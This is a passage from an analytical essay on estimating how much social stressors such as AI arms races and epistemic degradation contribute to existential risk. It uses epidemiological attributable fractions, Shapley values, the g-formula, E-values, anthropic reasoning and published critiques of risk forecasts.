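A sequential fraction is the share of the original risk that disappears when someone removes a stressor after removing certain others. Mason and Tu give an example from research on chronic cough. Smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%, so removing the dust after the smoking would prevent another 10%. In the main example, the reductions in percentage points are:

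| | Due to the race | Due to the degradation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race removed first | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Degradation removed first | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The total is the same in either order, but the whole interaction is attributed to whichever stressor comes first. The epidemiologists Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed in 1995 to average over every possible order. The race then accounts for 6 of the 16 points (37.5%) and the degradation for 5 (31%), which sum to the correct 69%. Gan used the same kind of average to divide up the danger from racing AI companies.

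Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. With two stressors, each gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction. *Mathematical indices for the influence of risk factors on the lethality* proves a related result for patients with several risk factors, where the Shapley value amounts to splitting each death equally among the patient's risk factors.

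The average divides the 11 points between the stressors without favouring either, and Erren and Morfeld recommend it for sharing responsibility. It might help two international bodies, one responsible for arms control and the other for public information, agree on how to split the cost of a joint programme.

The Shapley value doesn't predict what either body would achieve alone. Preventing the race would remove 9 points if the degradation remained and 3 if it had gone. The average, 6, would be the expected benefit only if there were an even chance that the degradation would be gone. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* shows a much wider gap between a factor's share and the effect of removing it alone. The paper models people who have to get past 11 barriers to correct an automated decision. Removing any one barrier hardly helps, because the other ten still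 block almost everyone, yet the Shapley value gives the largest barrier 11% of the total. The paper therefore calls these shares an allocation and not a causal claim.

A government deciding what to do next needs a sequential fraction. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) gives the example of choosing a target after a successful campaign against smoking. In its simulated data on strokes, diabetes had an average fraction of 3.9%, but a sequential fraction of only 2.3% if smoking and high blood pressure had already been eliminated. Similarly, someone who expects a treaty to end the AI race within a few years should value work on epistemic degradation at 2 points, not 5 or 8.

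Averaging over the orders takes more work as stressors are added. Ten stressors have more than 3.6 million orders, although Ferguson and O'Connell note that the calculation needs only the joint fractions for the 1,023 possible combinations. A computer can calculate these from patient data, but forecasters can't give 1,023 considered answers. Three stressors would require estimates of existential risk in eight worlds, which is probably close to the most a panel can handle.

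### When AI makes both stressors a little worse

AI is more likely to change the probability of each stressor than to create both from nothing. For example, AI might raise the chance of a race from 40% to 50% and the chance of epistemic degradation by the same amount. If the two stressors occur independently and the four risks from the main example stay the same, total risk rises from 7.96% to 9%, an increase of 1.04 percentage points.

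Calculating AI's contribution through each stressor separately, with the other left at 50%, gives 0.6 points for the race and 0.5 for the degradation. Their sum, 1.1, is only slightly too high. Double counting is therefore a serious problem for claims about removing whole stressors, but a minor one here for AI's smaller contributions to them.

It matters more whether AI makes the stressors occur together. If each stressor still had a 50% chance but both occurred in 30% of futures instead of 25%, the interaction would add another 0.3 points. Forecasters who estimate only the separate chance of each stressor would miss this, so they should also estimate the chance that both occur.

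### Stressors that worsen each other

Rowe and colleagues, quoted by Mason and Tu, objected to sequential and average fractions because they considered it unrealistic to eliminate one risk factor while the other "remains static". The objection is especially strong for social stressors. A government in an arms race may keep secrets and exaggerate its rival's progress, which damages trust. People who distrust everything a rival says may in turn support a faster race. This feedback is plausible, but its strength is unknown, so the numbers below only illustrate its possible effect.

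If ending the race in the main example also ended the epistemic degradation half of the time, the remaining risk would average 6% instead of 7%, and the race's attributable fraction would rise from 56% to 62.5%. The joint fraction would stay at 69%, because feedback between the stressors has no effect once both are permanently gone.

Standard causal diagrams can't contain loops, so to show the feedback an analyst has to give each stressor a separate entry for each period. A race in the 2030s can then affect trust in 2040, which can affect whether there is a race in the 2040s, and no arrow points back to an earlier date.

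In such a diagram, epistemic degradation in 2040 is a mediator for the early race, because some of that race's effect passes through it, and a confounder for the later race, because it makes both the later race and a catastrophe more likely. For example, suppose that an early race happens in half of all futures. Degradation follows in 60% of the futures with an early race and 20% of those without. A later race then happens in 80% of the futures with degradation and 30% of those without. Existential risk depends on the degradation and the later race, with the same four percentages as before.

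Three ways of comparing a race in both periods with no race in either give different answers:

| Method | Risk with both races | Risk with neither | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the degradation | 14.4% | 5.1% | 9.3 |
| Compare futures with equal degradation | 11.2% | 5.8% | 5.4 |
| Work forward through the diagram | 12.8% | 5.4% | 7.4 |

Ignoring the degradation overstates the effect, because futures that had a later race were more likely to be degraded already. The usual adjustment is to compare only futures with equal degradation, but this understates the effect because it leaves out the harm that the early race did by causing degradation.

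To estimate the combined effect of both races, the analyst works forward in time, imagining an early race in every future, then degradation in 60% of them, then a later race in every future. The risk is 16% in futures with degradation and 8% in the rest, so the overall risk is 60% × 16% + 40% × 8%, or 12.8%. Without either race, degradation occurs in 20% of futures, and the overall risk is 20% × 7% + 80% × 5%, or 5.4%. Epidemiologists call this method the g-formula.

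Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, faced the same problem in a study of strokes in 32 countries. Blood pressure mediates the effect of diet on stroke, but it confounds the effect of heart conditions because it helps cause them. They simulated how removing one risk factor would change every later one. Physical inactivity then had an average attributable fraction of 19.5%, compared with 16.5% in a model that left out its effects on other risk factors. The joint fraction for all ten risk factors was 88.6%.

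The method works only if the diagram is right, the researchers have measured every common cause of the variables in it, and their statistical models are correct. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge that their diagram was at best a rough approximation. They also collected information on risk factors after the strokes, so they couldn't always tell which one came first. For instance, some patients might have cut down on alcohol because of a heart condition.

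Researchers would need to measure arms races and epistemic degradation often enough to show which changed first. A survey of trust every ten years could not show this if a crisis can destroy trust in a month. They would also need to record events that affect both stressors, such as a change of government. Even if each stressor is either present or absent and only the previous period matters, two stressors require eight probabilities, one for the presence of each stressor after each of the four possible earlier combinations. Adding weakened institutions as a third stressor raises the number to 24. Past data could help estimate some of these, but AI may be changing the probabilities, so a pattern from the 2010s might not hold in the 2030s.

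## Testing an estimate and deciding what it can be used for

Every estimate so far depends on inputs that somebody had to choose. A sceptical reader can begin with a sensitivity analysis, which means changing those inputs to see how much the result changes.

### Changing the inputs

Suppose reasonable estimates range from 20% to 50% for the probability of a stressor, from 1.1 to 3 for its risk ratio, and from 1% to 17% for total existential risk. With the lowest values, Levin's formula gives an attributable fraction of 2%, so the stressor contributes 0.02 percentage points to total risk. With the highest values, the fraction is 50% and the contribution is 8.5 points, more than 400 times as much.

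Changing one input at a time shows how much of the spread in the estimate each input causes. With middle values of 35%, 1.5 and 6%, the stressor contributes 0.9 percentage points.

| Input changed | Range of the input | Contribution in points | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the stressor | 20% to 50% | 0.5 to 1.2 | 2 |
| Risk ratio | 1.1 to 3 | 0.2 to 2.5 | 12 |
| Total existential risk | 1% to 17% | 0.15 to 2.5 | 17 |

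Better evidence about how dangerous an arms race is would therefore narrow the estimate much more than better forecasts of whether one will happen, which would narrow it very little.

The full range also exaggerates the uncertainty, because its ends require all three inputs to be wrong in the same direction. Giving each input its low, middle or high value produces 27 combinations, and 21 of them fall between 0.09 and 3.4 points. The median is 0.5 points, but a few high combinations raise the mean to 1.5. If the combinations are equally likely, the mean is the right figure for expected losses, although about two thirds of the combinations are below it. They may not be equally likely, since someone who is worried about AI may choose high values for everything.

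The choice of ranges can also determine the result in advance. This analysis used only risk ratios from 1.1 to 3, so it could never have found that the stressor was harmless or protective. For arms races between great powers with nuclear weapons, the historical record doesn't exclude a ratio below 1. If the ratio were 0.9, the chance of a race 50% and the total risk 17%, the race would lower existential risk by 0.9 percentage points.

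### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Some ratios come from data, and for those the main worry is a confounder that the researchers did not measure. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and the statistician Peng Ding devised a measure of how strong it would have to be, called the E-value. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for an observed risk ratio RR above 1:

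E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 2, the E-value is about 3.4. A hidden confounder could explain the whole association if, after the researchers' adjustments, it had a risk ratio of 3.4 with both the exposure and the outcome. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

In the earlier example of tense and calm futures, the unadjusted risk ratio for arms races was 2.4, with an E-value of 4.2. Tension was four times as common in futures with a race, and it raised existential risk a little over threefold. That was not quite enough to explain the whole ratio, but it explained most of it, since the causal ratio was only 1.24. A high E-value makes it less likely that an effect is entirely spurious, but the true effect could still be much smaller than the observed one.

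Sample's historical comparison of disputes with and without an arms race has a ratio of 3.2 and an E-value of 5.8. Chance might have inflated that ratio, and *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* describes a second E-value that allows for this, calculated from the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. For Sample's data that end is about 1.7, with an E-value of 2.7. Long-standing hostility could plausibly make both an arms race and a war 2.7 times as likely, so confounding remains a serious possibility. Some of the disputes belong to the same wars, so the true interval is wider and the evidence that arms races lead to war is weaker still.

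The E-value is useful only where someone has measured a ratio. If a forecaster guesses that an arms race multiplies existential risk by 1.5, the formula gives 2.4, but there is no observed association for a confounder to explain away, and the guess itself may be wrong. For the last link, from war or distrust to existential catastrophe, every ratio so far has been a guess.

### One world without a catastrophe

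With only one world to observe, and no existential catastrophe in it, nobody can calculate that last ratio from the historical record.

Humanity's survival so far limits estimates of the total risk, but not by much. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. Ord's estimate of one in six per century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year, and at that rate humanity had an 86% chance of surviving this long. At 1% a year, the chance was 44%. The second rate is more than five times the first, but it makes our survival only about half as probable.

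A longer record gives tighter limits, but only for older dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used our species' survival for at least 200,000 years to limit the risk from natural hazards. If these hazards had caused extinction at a constant rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, humanity would have had only a one in ten chance of surviving that long. At 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance would have been about one in a million. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 0.01% per century.

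No such limit applies to nuclear weapons or AI, because our ancestors never faced them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are much larger. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious limit for natural hazards.

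### Whether survival distorts the record

Some researchers believe that survivorship bias affects the historical record of catastrophes. Nobody can look back on a past in which humanity died out, so every observer finds a record without human extinction. Similarly, a study of people who have reached 100 will find that none of them has died of a heart attack, whatever they eat.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would destroy all observers. In one example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Half of all periods have no eruption, and another 5% have one that people survive. Survivors would therefore find an eruption in only one of every 11 periods, and the true rate would be 5.5 times the rate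 they observed.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) applied the same reasoning to events that could destroy the planet or the observable universe. However often such events happened, observers would find themselves in a place that had so far escaped them. The paper proposed an upper limit on their frequency that doesn't rely on Earth's survival.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took a middle position. They modelled several ways early humans might have gained the ability to study their own past. If this ability could arise early by chance, the bias changed their limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The few species that survived a very high extinction rate would usually have gained the ability quickly, so they would look back on a short history, whereas ours is long. The bias could be severe only if gaining the ability always took nearly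 the same long time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. Suppose that survivors look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, in a particular period. These are the probabilities under two possible eruption rates:

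| | Eruption in 1 of 2 periods | Eruption in 1 of 11 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of this record if people survive | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Chance of surviving with this record | 0.005% | 0.35% |

Among survivors, the record is about four times as probable under the higher rate, the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But survival is 280 times as probable under the lower rate, so the combined evidence favours the lower rate by a factor of about 72. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel in general, so the observed frequency over a long enough history is a good guide to the true frequency.

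Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. Unlike us, the Martian could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, but we both have the same evidence about eruptions and should draw the same conclusion. By this argument, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' adjustment discards information because it assumes that humans survived long enough to study their past. Thomas's case seems stronger, although it depends on a disputed view of how people should reason from their own existence.

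The dispute makes little difference to estimates for social stressors. Arms races, ordinary wars and epidemics leave survivors to record them, so the data on these earlier links are mostly unaffected. Our survival since 1945 may be almost no evidence about existential risk if Ćirković and colleagues are right, and is weak evidence if Thomas is right.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is not:

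P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

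They applied this to the safety case for a particle collider. One analysis had used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of creating a substance that could consume the Earth at less than two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had ignored survivorship, but only after the collider had been running for five years. Ord and colleagues count this as a demonstrated flaw. If Thomas is right about survivorship, Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was wrong.

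Ord and colleagues say that the adjustment hardly matters when the original estimate is moderately high, because it might change 10% only to 10.001%. That assumes a small chance of error. An estimate of a stressor's contribution could easily have a 40% chance of resting on an unsound argument. The same formula works for expected contributions. Suppose that a reader who rejected the argument would expect the stressor to add 1 percentage point:

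| Calculated contribution | Contribution after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.41 points |
| 8.5 points | 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.5 points |

The low estimate rises twentyfold, while the high one falls by about a third, so very low estimates are especially suspect. The range is much narrower, but only because the reader supplied a figure of 1 point without giving any argument for it.

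Ord and colleagues look for errors separately in the theory, the model and the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Clare's omission of tension between states that never fight could be the same kind of error, and checking the multiplication would not reveal it.

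They also recommend having other people repeat the work, assigning a separate team to argue against it, and testing the same method on smaller disasters that happen often enough to be counted. A second argument helps most if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 40% chance of being unsound, there is a 16% chance that both are. Righetti's model and the survey of epidemic forecasts are not independent.

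### The case against the numbers

Some critics think these repairs can't make the numbers fit for use. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize the field's definitions as well as its methods. They argue that terms such as "humanity's potential" conceal judgements about which futures are valuable, and don't specify how much of that potential must be lost for a risk to count as existential. They also reject a sharp division between direct hazards and indirect risk factors. The supposedly direct route from AI to extinction is itself speculative, and in their view researchers prioritize it partly because they can tell a more complete story about it.

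Cremer and Kemp recommend borrowing from climate science and disaster research, which consider how vulnerable people are and how they respond, as well as the hazard itself. In their view, researchers should ask how much something raises the overall likelihood of extinction in a given state of the world, and by what routes, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk. An attributable fraction is an attempt to answer almost exactly the question they propose. They therefore support studying social stressors, but their criticism implies that anyone who does so should state which outcomes count as catastrophes and let people with other values repeat the calculation.

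In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a theory, or relying on personal judgement. Extinction from AI has no close precedent. It also has no theory like the one that lets scientists extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

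A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate rare dangers accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. This person would hugely overestimate one-in-a-million dangers, but with one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that a forecaster without this fault was better. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or forecast it. They also think that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it imposes burdensome restrictions.

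The way researchers ask for a probability can greatly change the answer. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the researchers then showed them examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million. titotal concludes that estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

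This is strong evidence against relying on the public's figure for total risk, but it does not show that people's risk ratios are equally unstable. A panel could use both formats to estimate existential risk with and without an arms race. If the totals differed a thousandfold between formats but the ratio stayed near 1.5, the attributable fraction might still be useful.

### Replies to the critics

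*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, using words like "negligible" that readers interpret differently. Governments also have to divide money and attention between asteroids, climate change and AI, with or without good numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the product manager asks how large that increase would be.

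The reply also argues that the exact probability matters less than identifying warning signs and recording how people would respond to them. Suppose one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. After an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day, the first raises their estimate to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. The sizes of these revisions show that the attack surprised only the first person.

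The reply is right that decisions involve judgements about probability, but this doesn't make the numbers accurate. Writing a guess down does let other people see what it implies and challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor think some forecasts can be useful, such as those of AI milestones or of military spending on AI. Both could inform the earlier links in an estimate for an arms race.

They advise governments to choose policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether such policies should also work well if the risk is high. Policies on social stressors may meet both requirements more easily, because governments have other reasons to prevent wars and improve public information.

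### Testing whether rankings survive

People also often defend poor estimates by saying they can still rank dangers correctly. Comparing the attributable fractions of two stressors cancels out total existential risk, which was the largest source of uncertainty in the earlier example. But the fractions are still uncertain, ranging from 2% to 50%, or about a factor of five on either side of 10%.

Suppose that each of two estimates has a 90% chance of being within a factor of five of the truth, and that overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. The chance that the stressor with the larger estimate really is the larger one depends on the gap between the estimates and on whether they share the same errors:

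| Larger estimate divided by smaller | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors (correlation of 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 56% | 63% |
| 2 | 69% | 84% |
| 5 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 95% | Over 99% |

The earlier figures attributed an eighth of existential risk to weakened institutions and a tenth to great-power war, a ratio of 1.25. That ranking is little better than a coin toss. In Clare's model of the routes from war to catastrophe, new weapons accounted for more than 99% of the risk, so that ranking is much more reliable, provided the model did not leave out an important route. Two estimates are most likely to share errors when the stressors work through the same hazard, so comparing two causes of engineered pandemics is easier than comparing an arms race with distrust of the news.

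Comparing a stressor with a hazard again requires an estimate of total risk, but some of these rankings are robust. The lowest contribution in the earlier range was 0.02 percentage points. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural hazards, based on the history of the genus *Homo*, is about 0.01 points a century. The stressor therefore adds more risk even with every input at its lowest value. With their looser limit of 0.11 points, the stressor's contribution is still larger in 23 of the 27 combinations of inputs. The comparison is imperfect because their limits cover only extinction, and it fails if the stressor's risk ratio could be 1 or less.

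### Finding links, ranking stressors and setting budgets

The evidence is already good enough for finding neglected links, which requires a believable mechanism but no precise magnitude. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks. The policy covered large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model", such as thousands of deaths. An arms race set off by advances in AI, or a gradual loss of trust in democratic institutions, could lead to far more deaths and still fall outside that definition. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating such causal chains in software, but warns that the predictions would need rigorous testing.

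An analyst who ranks stressors should also report how often the order changes when the inputs change, and treat stressors as tied if small changes reverse their order. The evidence can support sorting stressors into a few broad groups, but not ranking them individually.

Setting budgets is harder still. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, quotes Ord's rule that spending should be proportional to each risk's share of the total if nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce. If a stressor's fraction is between 2% and 50%, applying the rule could give it anything from $2 million to $50 million of a $100 million budget. The fractions for several stressors can also add up to more than 100%. A budget should depend on how much risk each extra dollar removes. Estimating that requires a potential impact fraction for a particular programme.

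It also depends on what a reduction in risk is worth. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that common calculations overstate this value, partly because they ignore the other dangers humanity would still face. Suppose that existential risk is the same in every century, and that removing a stressor eliminates a tenth of this century's risk. If the risk is 17% a century, this prevents 1.7 percentage points of risk, but humanity could expect to survive only about six centuries. If the risk is 1%, it prevents 0.1 points, but humanity could expect to survive about 100 centuries. In both cases, the expected gain is ten more years of survival. Much larger gains require the risk to fall in later centuries, so a budget based on them also needs a forecast of the risk in those centuries.

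A government deciding whether to fund one programme can avoid some of these problems by working backwards from its decision. Suppose the programme would remove a tenth of a stressor's contribution, and the government would fund it if it lowered existential risk by at least 0.01 percentage points. The stressor would then have to contribute at least 0.1 points, which it does in 23 of the 27 combinations. If the programme cost more and had to lower the risk by at least 0.1 points, the stressor would have to contribute at least 1 point, which it does in only 10 combinations. The government would then have good reason to pay for better evidence about the risk ratio first.
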